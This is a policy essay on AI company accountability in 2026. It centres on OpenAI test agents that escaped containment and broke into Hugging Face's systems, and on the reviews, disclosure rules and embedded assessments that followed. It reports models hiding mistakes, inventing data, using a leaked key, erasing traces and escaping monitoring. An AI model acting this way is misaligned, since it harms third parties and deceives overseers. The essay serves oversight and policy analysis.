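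The company gave two main reasons. First, it had become hard to tell when a model crosses a dangerous threshold. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* reports that Anthropic had found the thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Second, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it would not help anyone for the company to stop alone while competitors raced ahead. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds public safety goals and regular risk reports.

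Both reasons are serious. If a careful company stops and careless ones continue, the world may be no safer. But competition was already fierce in 2023, and a promise to pause matters only when a company would otherwise want to continue. Anthropic announced the change publicly, whereas the NSA secretly abandoned its limits on domestic spying in 2001.

That spring OpenAI moved in the opposite direction, from voluntary practice towards legal duty. On 28 May OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, which it said would explain how its safety and security practices align with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. The framework covers risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, as well as incident response and the use of outside experts. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework remains in place and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires.

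Anthropic had made a similar split in December 2025, when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its scaling policy, according to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*. Each company now has one document that the law requires and another that it can rewrite freely. California can fine a large developer for violating the required document. The developer still writes most of that document, and can weaken it as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore makes it harder for a company to break commitments or drop them quietly, but does little to stop it from dropping them publicly.

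Anthropic's February 2026 change also affected its whistleblowing policy, which covers breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. In December 2025, an employee could have used the whistleblowing policy to report that the company was training a model it had promised to pause. After the change, continuing the training would no longer have broken that promise, so the employee would have had much less to report.

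## July to December 2026: OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face

Most of the AI company employees who went public in 2024 warned about harm that had not happened yet. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's computer systems. Over the next five months, OpenAI paused training twice, invited outside researchers to study part of the incident, set itself deadlines for reporting its models' misbehaviour, and gave four organisations limited access to its internal work.

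### Who announced what first

Hugging Face told the public about the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives most of these dates:

- 16 July: Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it.
- 17 July: OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.
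- 19 July: One of OpenAI's internal monitoring tools raised an alert.
- 20 July: OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.
- 21 July: OpenAI said so publicly.
- 29 July: Hugging Face published a technical account of the attack.
- 5 August: OpenAI staff gave further details at Black Hat, a security conference.
- 18 August: OpenAI announced a pause in some of its training.
- 26 August: OpenAI published its own investigation, and two outside groups published theirs.

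OpenAI admitted responsibility one day after finding the evidence. By comparison, staff at MI5 knew for about three years that a system was breaking data rules before the agency told its commissioner. But the attack was already public and Hugging Face was investigating it, so OpenAI's admission is weak evidence that the company would have announced an attack nobody else had noticed.

OpenAI was much slower to discover what its agents were doing. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) lists three missed chances. One team saw forbidden internet access in late May, another found related activity on 27 June, and an outage set off a security incident on 5 July. OpenAI conceded in its August report that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response.

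That is an admission of incompetence, and in Kim and colleagues' experiments an apology worked best for that kind of failure. The known dates are consistent with incompetence. To rule out something worse, outsiders would need records of what each team did with its warning and whom it told.

### Two pauses in training

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI attributed the August pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. That level is defined in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rulebook for dangerous capabilities.

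News reports differed on how much training OpenAI had paused. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused its frontier training efforts. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that it had halted its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. eWeek's description is narrower and probably more accurate, since OpenAI described a two-week pause in part of its work.

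OpenAI had launched Astra by 11 September (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*), so the pause had not long delayed the model that helped to prompt it. OpenAI added safeguards before the launch. Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company now monitored everything Astra did, including its written reasoning, and required an alignment test before more staff could use it. Lehane is OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, and the company designed the test itself.

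OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*. This time OpenAI stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models. The fixes it made that summer had evidently not been enough. Still, it stopped more of its work for what seems to have been a much smaller event, which is some evidence that it had become more cautious.

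During the second pause, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star", so any documents that supported the restart three days later probably didn't amount to a full safety case.

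Siddiqui reported in September that Sam Altman had also told staff OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. A coordinated pause would address Anthropic's argument from February that a company achieves nothing by stopping alone, but the rivals would have to agree.

### Three reviewers and six days

OpenAI asked METR and another AI safety group, Redwood Research, to examine the incident. METR sent Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk, and Redwood sent Ryan Greenblatt. The three had six days on site to study well over a thousand long transcripts and more than a million message-board entries. They could not read everything, so their investigation, which Greenblatt half-jokingly called a "slop-vestigation", relied heavily on analysis by Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident.

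OpenAI chose the reviewers and set the review's scope. According to Jackson and Ford, it did not let the reviewers use the unreleased model that ran 95 per cent of the agents, and it gave them a much more complete dataset only near the end. Greenblatt wrote that the late data greatly changed the reviewers' understanding of what the agents were trying to do. A review that ended a few days earlier might have reached the wrong conclusion.

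The reviewers could examine only part of the period. Jackson and Ford date that part from 26 June to 13 July, while Forlini dates it from 7 to 13 July. METR described its transcripts as "focused on activity in July 7-13", which might explain the difference. Either way, the review left out the first warning in late May and the week when OpenAI found out what had happened. The reviewers could therefore explain a good deal about the agents but much less about OpenAI's own conduct, for which readers have to rely on the company's 37-page report.

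Forlini noted that the report also omitted the instructions OpenAI's researchers had given the agents, and that it was less technical than Hugging Face's account, which included code and evidence from the company's systems. OpenAI did not answer her question about the missing instructions. The risk of helping the next attacker may justify some omissions, but it is harder to see how it justifies leaving out the instructions for a test.

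The outside review was still useful. The reviewers had read the agents' raw reasoning, which allowed their 91-page report to correct a common misunderstanding in the press about the agents' motive. METR thanked OpenAI for the transcripts and the conversations with staff, and said the arrangement "sets an excellent precedent". Cotra also thought nobody should have to depend on companies volunteering for such reviews, a view that has since contributed to calls for compulsory investigations.

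Members of Congress wrote letters about the incident, and Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026). Companies do not have to answer such letters. The three invited researchers had six days and far less power than the courts that forced tobacco companies and dioceses to open their files.

### The German wiki

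OpenAI was less forthcoming about agents filling a German wiki. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks and said nothing. The company acknowledged its role and said it was "past time" to set standards for reporting such behaviour, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

The confirmation seems to date from early September, because Lehane wrote on the 9th that OpenAI had announced the planned framework the week before. If Reuters was right, the company's leaders probably knew about the wiki in August, while OpenAI was publishing what it had learned from Hugging Face. Silence about a known incident could be more damaging than the July delay in noticing the attack, which OpenAI could explain as poor monitoring. But OpenAI may have been waiting for an investigation to finish, and a few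 weeks is not long for that.

The rules in force did not clearly require OpenAI to disclose a wiki full of agents. The Next Web pointed out that the EU code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that the wiki was not obviously either.

Lehane said OpenAI wanted a law requiring prompt written notice to affected organisations. Notice would be required when a model gets around another organisation's security controls without permission and materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential information. Hugging Face would have qualified for notice, but the wiki might not have, since anyone can usually edit a wiki without getting around controls. OpenAI also wanted federal reporting rules for other serious incidents but had not yet decided which incidents to cover.

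### How the September disclosure procedure works

OpenAI published its reporting framework on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Misalignment here means that a model acts against its developer's intentions or safety rules. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, describe the procedure:

1. Any employee may flag a suspected case.
2. OpenAI's safety and alignment teams review it and put it on one of three tracks.
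3. If the case is "ready for disclosure", OpenAI reports it publicly within 6 business days. If it needs a "minor investigation", the limit is 12 business days. A "larger investigation" takes longer, and this track is generally for complex cases that involve third parties.
4. Security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay publication on any track. Responsible disclosure means giving the owner of a vulnerable system time to fix it before publishing the flaw. OpenAI may issue a first notice while it is still investigating.
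5. An employee who thinks OpenAI should disclose a case, but whom the reviewers overrule, can appeal to senior leadership.

Suppose an engineer flags that a model in training has been deleting error messages from its own reports, and on a Monday the reviewers decide they already understand the problem. Barring holidays, OpenAI should publish by Tuesday of the following week. If the reviewers want to check whether other models do the same, the deadline moves to Wednesday of the week after that, 16 calendar days after their Monday decision.

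Now suppose they discover that the model also copied a file to another company's server. Because the case involves a third party, it will probably go on the slow track, which has no comparable deadline. The engineer thinks the other company's customers should be told now and appeals to senior leadership, who agree with the reviewers, and the procedure ends there. Under OpenAI's January whistleblowing policy, the engineer can still go to the authorities, but telling a journalist would count as misconduct.

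The procedure is therefore quickest for incidents that stay inside OpenAI. An incident like the one at Hugging Face, which harmed an outsider, would probably have gone on the track with the loosest time limit. Some delay is reasonable in those cases, for example while systems are unpatched or police are investigating. OpenAI could still promise a short first notice by a fixed date, but so far it has said only that it may issue one.

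The reviewers also decide what counts as a case. OpenAI told Fried and Sabin that the framework favours openness when an incident's importance is uncertain, and that it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators. Until those criteria exist, outsiders who see few cases in a month can't tell whether few incidents occurred or the reviewers raised the threshold for counting them.

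### The first six reports

OpenAI disclosed six incidents on the day it published the framework. In these incidents, its models hid mistakes, invented data, used a leaked access key, uploaded files to public websites and passed messages between training runs that should have been separate. Constantin (2026) reported in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* that all six involved unreleased research models or training runs. Outsiders would have had little chance of finding most of the incidents, so these disclosures are better evidence of candour than the admission about Hugging Face. They also resemble the "admissions against interest" that FAS recommended to intelligence agencies.

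Fried and Sabin put the earliest incident in October, which must mean October 2025, but OpenAI said it had observed all six incidents in the previous six months. Both accounts could be true if the model misbehaved in October and staff didn't notice until the spring or later. In that case, the deadline of 6 or 12 days would matter less than the months before anyone flagged the behaviour.

Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, attributed the incidents partly to models improving faster than the company had expected and partly to weak internal controls. Many security experts put more weight on the weak controls, Fried and Sabin reported, and thought basic precautions would have prevented many such incidents. OpenAI went further in its own post, saying the industry could not keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". It is unusual for a company to say this about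 its main business, but the statement helps make the case for rules that would slow OpenAI's competitors too.

### A resignation and three dismissals

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in the same period. Siddiqui linked OpenAI's more cautious tone in September partly to employee resignations and to warnings from former researchers that spread widely online. People who resign give up a salary and possibly a good deal of equity, so a resignation is stronger evidence of sincere concern than a post by someone with nothing to lose. It is not strong evidence that the concern is correct, because colleagues who saw the same things and stayed may have judged them differently.

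In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been a contact for the outside review. A company has an obvious motive to remove people who help outsiders find embarrassing facts, and to deny doing so. But safety researchers can also break confidentiality rules or do their jobs badly, and an employer that dismisses them for it will usually be reluctant to publish the details. A researcher who has just lost a job may sincerely connect the dismissal to a safety concern when managers had another reason.

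Some records would help to decide between these accounts:

- whether managers had documented a complaint about each researcher before that person raised a concern or spoke to the reviewers;
- whether OpenAI had dismissed other staff for the same conduct;
- who made the decision, and whether that person knew about any safety reports.

A court could order OpenAI to produce these. If the researchers showed that reports protected by SB 53 had contributed to their dismissal, the burden of proof would shift to OpenAI. But the law doesn't obviously protect someone for being a point of contact, because helping reviewers the company invited is ordinary work and may not involve reporting a danger or a violation.

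The dismissal of a contact could make other employees warier of talking to outsiders, even if OpenAI had proper reasons for it. OpenAI could have reduced that risk by asking someone independent to review the decision and publish a conclusion without the personal details.

### From "employee-like access" to four pilots

Altman promised on 12 September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes this as a response to a similar pledge by Anthropic. Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also called for embedded evaluators that month.

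Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the technical case for them. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. The Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so no test of a finished model could have caught it. Apollo does such assessments and stands to gain from more of them, but the argument is hard to fault.

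In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than a hundred researchers and others set out what such evaluators would need. Evaluators should have full editorial control, no other significant business with the company and no payment that depends on their findings. They should also be able to describe their methods, access and the terms they work under.

OpenAI published its own principles in September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they give the company time to fix problems assessors find before the findings are published. This delay protects the public when assessors find a security hole, but if they find that managers ignored a warning, it mostly gives the managers time to prepare a reply.

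The White House then reached an accord with AI companies that included independent assessments. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, claimed that the accord contained a giant loophole and asked who would audit the auditors. She has a commercial interest because she runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, but her question is fair. PwC, also an outside assessor, approved Facebook's privacy controls while Facebook was keeping quiet about Cambridge Analytica.

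On 16 November OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It presented the programme as part of its commitments under the accord and, as Mowshowitz pointed out, did not mention Altman's promise.

| Assessor | What it will study | Main access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | It can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
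| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its researchers work with OpenAI on the models' internals | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably its monitoring systems | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | The first phase covers one run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests catch deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

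#### Access

Critics immediately compared these terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read Slack, the company's internal messaging service. Transluce, one of the assessors, agrees in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers called the conditions unacceptable.

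OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Giving assessors full access at once would be risky for a company, especially when some of them also work with its competitors, but Altman did not include these qualifications when he used the phrase "employee-like access".

Access to Slack would let assessors see what staff told each other at the time. It would be harder for a manager to rewrite months of old messages than to prepare for an interview. In July the most useful evidence about OpenAI's own conduct would probably have been the messages people sent after the warnings in May and June.

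#### Publication

If an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo can't publish this on the engineer's word alone. It needs a formal statement from OpenAI or records that prove it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumour, because one engineer may be mistaken, but a true and embarrassing fact can stay secret if Apollo can't see the records.

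Informal conversations are restricted too. OpenAI approves a list of employees who may talk to Apollo's assessors, and if anyone else approaches the assessors, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantial discussion. An employee who wants to warn Apollo privately would therefore do better to use the anonymous hotline or go to the authorities.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, Apollo calls its right to explain the limits of its work publicly essential to the deal. Transluce has a similar right and will report which access requests OpenAI granted and which it refused.

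The most serious restriction bars Transluce from publishing about internal-only models. An unreleased model ran nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face. If Transluce found the same tendencies in a similar internal-only model this winter, it could not tell the public.

#### Disputes and conflicts of interest

Transluce could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report. Disputes about access or redactions go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee, though Transluce can also approach the committee directly. This is better than letting the managers under review make the final decision. But the committee is still part of OpenAI's governance, and the public will learn what it did with a secret finding only if it chooses to disclose that.

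Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI supplies the computing power and office space and must approve the people Transluce sends. OpenAI's terms also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

Goodfire is the hardest to describe as independent. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work, but he counts the refusal in its favour. That is reasonable, since a firm that only wanted OpenAI's money could have sold. Even so, Goodfire's main job is to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models, which may make the models safer but is closer to consulting than to oversight.

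None of the four could have produced full results by early December. Transluce was only due to start that month and could finish in mid-January at the earliest, and Apollo's four months of work will run into 2027. METR had already completed one exercise testing OpenAI's monitors. Transluce's list of refused requests will probably be the first useful sign.

### The November containment rules

Two days after naming the assessors, OpenAI described how it now contains its models. Frontier training runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the barriers. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The Japanese report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) adds that work stops automatically if monitors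 detect that a model has reached the internet.

The 35-second limit would have made little difference in July, because OpenAI took about a week to realise what its agents had done. The automatic stop addresses that problem more directly, but only if the monitors work, so METR's planned assessment of them could be the most valuable part of the programme.

*Managing frontier AI risk* also covers incident response and disclosure, so OpenAI now treats reporting as part of managing risk instead of a separate matter for its communications staff. The only firm deadlines are still those in the September procedure.

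### Who could hold OpenAI to these reforms

The four questions from the start give fairly similar answers for each reform.

| Reform | Who can revoke it | Which outsiders see the records | What happens if OpenAI breaks it | Whether measured conduct changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pauses | OpenAI decided when to stop and restart | None had a right to | Criticism | A model reached the internet again in September |
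| Disclosure procedure | OpenAI | The public sees OpenAI's summaries | An employee can appeal to senior leaders | Six reports on the first day, with no outside count to compare them with |
| Embedded assessments | OpenAI, once the short agreements end | Four assessors see selected records | Assessors can publicise some disputes | Too early to know |
| November containment rules | OpenAI | METR and Apollo see some monitoring records | Criticism | No outside measurement yet |

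The embedded assessments do best on the four tests. They are written agreements, and they let outsiders see some original records, which is probably the most important test. But they are short, and OpenAI could decline to renew any of them next year without breaking a written promise, except perhaps to Transluce, since the two have agreed that they intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027. The accord may make it more awkward for OpenAI to stop the assessments altogether.

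OpenAI could considerably strengthen the disclosure procedure without waiting for Congress by writing the 6-day and 12-day limits into the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to publish. Missing either limit could then become illegal. The fines would be small, and OpenAI could later amend the framework, but it would have to do so publicly.

We will not learn much about OpenAI's conduct from the number of reported incidents for a while, because better monitoring should increase it, as it did at the invented chemical works. A rise in 2027 could therefore be good news. The delay between an incident and its discovery would be a more useful measure. That delay was about a week for the Hugging Face attack and perhaps several months for some of the six cases in September. OpenAI could publish it for every incident, and an assessor with access to the logs could check it.

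### How Anthropic compares

In June 2026 Anthropic urged a temporary pause in AI development to discuss the risks, but it did not respond when OpenAI announced a pause in August. Jackson and Ford thought this silence looked worse because of the earlier call and because Anthropic had security incidents of its own that year. The silence does look inconsistent, although it fits the position Anthropic took in February, when it withdrew its promise to pause alone.

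Anthropic moved faster than OpenAI on outside access. It made the pledge that Altman then matched, and by early November this access had led to a published report on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to NPR, the report prompted concern about how close the leading companies were to AI that improves itself, and some people called for new regulation.

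But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason, since a description of how to speed up AI research would be valuable to competitors and possibly dangerous, but readers have almost no way to check it. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment where the evidence was most ambiguous.

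The assessment also contains little about how Anthropic handled its security incidents, because METR was answering a different question. On incident handling, the review of the Hugging Face incident remains the better model, despite its limits. OpenAI let outsiders read the raw reasoning of agents that had attacked another company, and those outsiders published 91 pages about it.

### Public trust before and after July

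Americans had little confidence in AI companies before the incident. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 59 per cent had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Gallup and Bentley University found that the share who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly rose from 21 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025. These questions covered American companies or businesses in general, so they are only a rough guide to opinions of OpenAI.

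After July, worries about catastrophic risk from AI "captured public attention", as NPR put it. That doesn't show whether trust fell, and most people had little trust to begin with. To measure a change in trust, pollsters would need to repeat the earlier questions in the same words. Even then, they would struggle to separate the effect of the Hugging Face incident from that of everything else people heard about AI in 2026.

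In September, less than two months after OpenAI admitted responsibility, demand for Astra was so high that the company temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. By O'Neill's standard, this demand is better evidence of trust than a poll, because customers had alternatives. But customers were mostly judging whether Astra would be useful to them. The victim in July was another company, so a customer could have thought OpenAI was careless with its agents and still had good reason to subscribe.

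## 2025–2026: rules proposed for AI from other industries

OpenAI can cancel most of the safeguards it announced after the Hugging Face attack. Since 2025, policy writers have proposed rules that no developer could cancel on its own, and most of their proposals borrow from another industry, often aviation.

### Investigating accidents

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American air crashes and other serious transport accidents. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in the mid-1970s, so it can criticise the department's regulators as freely as it criticises companies. It can inspect wreckage and company records and issue subpoenas, but it cannot write rules or fine anyone.

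Its investigation of Alaska Airlines flight 1282 shows the limits of those powers. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 soon after take-off from Portland, Oregon, and investigators found that four bolts had been missing. The investigators could demand Boeing's records, but Boeing had no paperwork on the removal of the panel at its factory. The cockpit voice recorder kept only two hours of sound and had already recorded over the accident.

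The NTSB makes the airline, the manufacturer and often the unions "parties" to an investigation, because their engineers know the equipment best. Parties help collect facts and may propose conclusions, but they cannot send lawyers or insurers, and the board writes the report. When Boeing gave journalists unpublished details about an accident investigation in June 2024, the NTSB stopped sharing investigative information with the company. A year later the board blamed the accident on Boeing's poor training and supervision of factory workers, and found that weak oversight by the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had contributed. Courts can't use the board's conclusions in lawsuits for damages, so companies have less reason to obstruct its investigations.

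The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can only recommend changes. In July 2026 its chair, Jennifer Homendy, urged Congress to settle a months-long dispute over competing aviation safety measures (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*).

METR proposed something similar for AI about a week after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants developers to log incidents in which agents misbehave, and it wants independent researchers to lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst ones. In May, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents at leading developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by faking results or covering their tracks.

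Investigators would first establish which models took part, which safeguards were running, and whether the agents deceived people or colluded. Then they would look for the cause in the models' training. They might search the training data for similar episodes, or train a model without part of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts and interview staff.

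METR's reviewers could not use the main model involved when they visited OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* reports that OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. METR stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. An investigator with the NTSB's powers could have demanded access to the model and decided what to publish.

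Evidence can also disappear, as it did from the cockpit recorder. Carson (2026) leads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI regulation. In *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow*, he argues that developers should have to report serious incidents during internal training and testing and keep the logs. Keeping logs is especially important because, by his account, OpenAI's agents tried to erase traces of what they had done.

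The aviation comparison is weaker on speed. The NTSB often takes more than a year to finish a major investigation, which is tolerable because an aircraft type flies for decades. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and by then a developer may have replaced the model. The findings would still be useful if the developer trained its next model the same way. METR also suggests narrower early investigations to establish the basic facts sooner.

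Independence is also harder to achieve in AI. The NTSB does not need an airline's goodwill to investigate the next crash, whereas METR has run pilot projects with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, any of which could stop cooperating. Few outsiders can do this work, so a public board for AI would probably have to borrow company engineers, as the NTSB already does. The NTSB keeps control because it can exclude a company that breaks the rules, and a board for AI would need the same power.

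The United States has tried a weaker version of this for hacking. In 2022 the Biden administration set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had no subpoena power and included technology executives among its members. It still published a scathing report on Microsoft's security in 2024. But the board was created by executive order, and in January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese hacking of American phone companies. In November 2026 lawmakers from both parties backed a bill to create a review board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Even a board created by Congress could lose its quorum, as the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board did.

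### Confidential reports of mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Some weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976 to fill that gap. NASA runs it on the FAA's behalf, because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, cite it as an example of confidential reporting. Suppose a pilot drifts away from an assigned altitude:

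1. The pilot sends NASA a report within ten days.
2. NASA removes the names and other identifying details and returns a dated receipt. It uses the report to warn others about the hazard.
3. If the FAA learns of the mistake some other way, it can still record a violation. But when the pilot produces the receipt, it does not impose a fine or suspend the licence.

The immunity does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and it does not protect a pilot whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

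AI engineers have no licence to lose, so one who left an access key where an agent could find it would be more afraid of being fired, or of being sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement. An AI version of the aviation system would therefore have to protect people mainly from their employers. It could also reduce penalties for companies that promptly report near misses. It should probably exclude incidents that harm outsiders, as the aviation system excludes accidents, because otherwise a company could escape punishment by reporting first.

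Under that rule, investigators would have handled the Hugging Face attack itself. But the forbidden internet access that one OpenAI team noticed in late May was the sort of near miss the aviation system collects. If someone on the team had thought it worth reporting, an outside body could have warned other developers about it.

Anonymity would be much harder to preserve in AI than in aviation. Thousands of crews fly similar aircraft on similar routes, but only a few companies train the most capable models, so a rival could often guess which one had a particular failure. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that developers report confidentially to government, and that agencies pass anonymised lessons to the rest of the industry. They would make reporting compulsory for developers and voluntary for users, and begin with a narrow list of harms so that trivial reports don't crowd out serious ones.

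They also acknowledge that people under-report even when the law requires reports, as with vaccine reactions. They find that such systems work best when the people reporting want the same problems fixed as the regulator does. Pilots share the regulator's interest in safety because they fly on the planes themselves. An AI developer might want its rivals to learn about a dangerous flaw, or might prefer to let them discover it on their own.

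### An office for whistleblowers

Some dangers will stay hidden because managers don't want them known. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) proposes a government office to receive and investigate reports from across the AI industry. To find out what leads people to come forward, Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower support group. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. Beri and Baker recorded 58 facts about each from interviews, news reports and academic work, usually spending 1.5 to 3 hours per case.

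At least 26 of the 30 whistleblowers seemed to have acted partly for moral reasons. Money played a part in only 8 cases, but only 4 people had used a legal process that could have paid them. Beri and Baker therefore base their argument for rewards mostly on experiments and on the record of the SEC, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalty. They suggest paying AI whistleblowers a higher share unless the penalties are very large.

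Paying whistleblowers a percentage of the fine would give them little under present law. The largest fine for one violation of SB 53, California's AI safety law, is $1 million, so a 30 per cent share would be $300,000. That is far less than the roughly $2 million Daniel Kokotajlo put at risk by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. If the danger they reported broke no law, there would be no fine to share.

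Only 4 of the 30 sought anonymity, including Thomas Tamm, who had told the *New York Times* about warrantless wiretapping. All four got it at first, but two later lost it. Beri and Baker recommend anonymous reporting because employers or others retaliated against at least 17 of the 30. The recommendation is sensible, though their sample offers little direct support for it.

They also want the office to have enough staff, and to advise people who aren't sure whether they have seen a violation. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and paid 47 whistleblowers. Critics say it had only 30 to 50 employees to sift the tips, or 500 or more each. An AI office would surely receive fewer, but its staff would have to judge technical claims about unreleased models, and developers can pay people with those skills far more than a government can.

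Beri and Baker acknowledge the limits of their sample. They drew names at random, but from lists of famous people who had succeeded in exposing something. Anonymous whistleblowers are less likely to become famous, so the sample's figure of 4 in 30 probably understates how common they are. The lists also leave out people whose warnings achieved nothing and, more importantly, people who kept quiet, so the study can't show which protections would have persuaded silent colleagues to speak up. The lists may also favour sympathetic characters, which would exaggerate the role of conscience, although Beri and Baker checked people's stated motives against other accounts.

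The cases also moved slowly by AI standards. Continuous wrongdoing with a known end date typically lasted about three years. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. A developer can train, release and replace a model in less than a year, so an AI office would have to act on tips much faster than seems normal from these cases.

### Compulsory disclosure

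Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned the California report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter AI safety bill. It draws on several earlier technologies:

- **Tobacco.** From the companies' decades of denial, Bommasani and colleagues conclude that disclosure is necessary but that someone independent must check it.
- **Oil.** A 1968 study for the industry's trade association warned that carbon dioxide could melt ice caps and raise sea levels. Companies later stressed the uncertainty in public. Outside assessment might have given governments better evidence sooner.
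- **The internet.** In 1988 a graduate student's program spread to between 5 and 10 per cent of connected machines within a day. Researchers had warned about such weaknesses years earlier, but engineers had already built them into the network, and they were hard to remove.
- **Seat belts.** Volvo introduced the modern belt in 1959 and the United States required belts in new cars from 1968, over the industry's opposition. The rule did not make cars useless or unaffordable.

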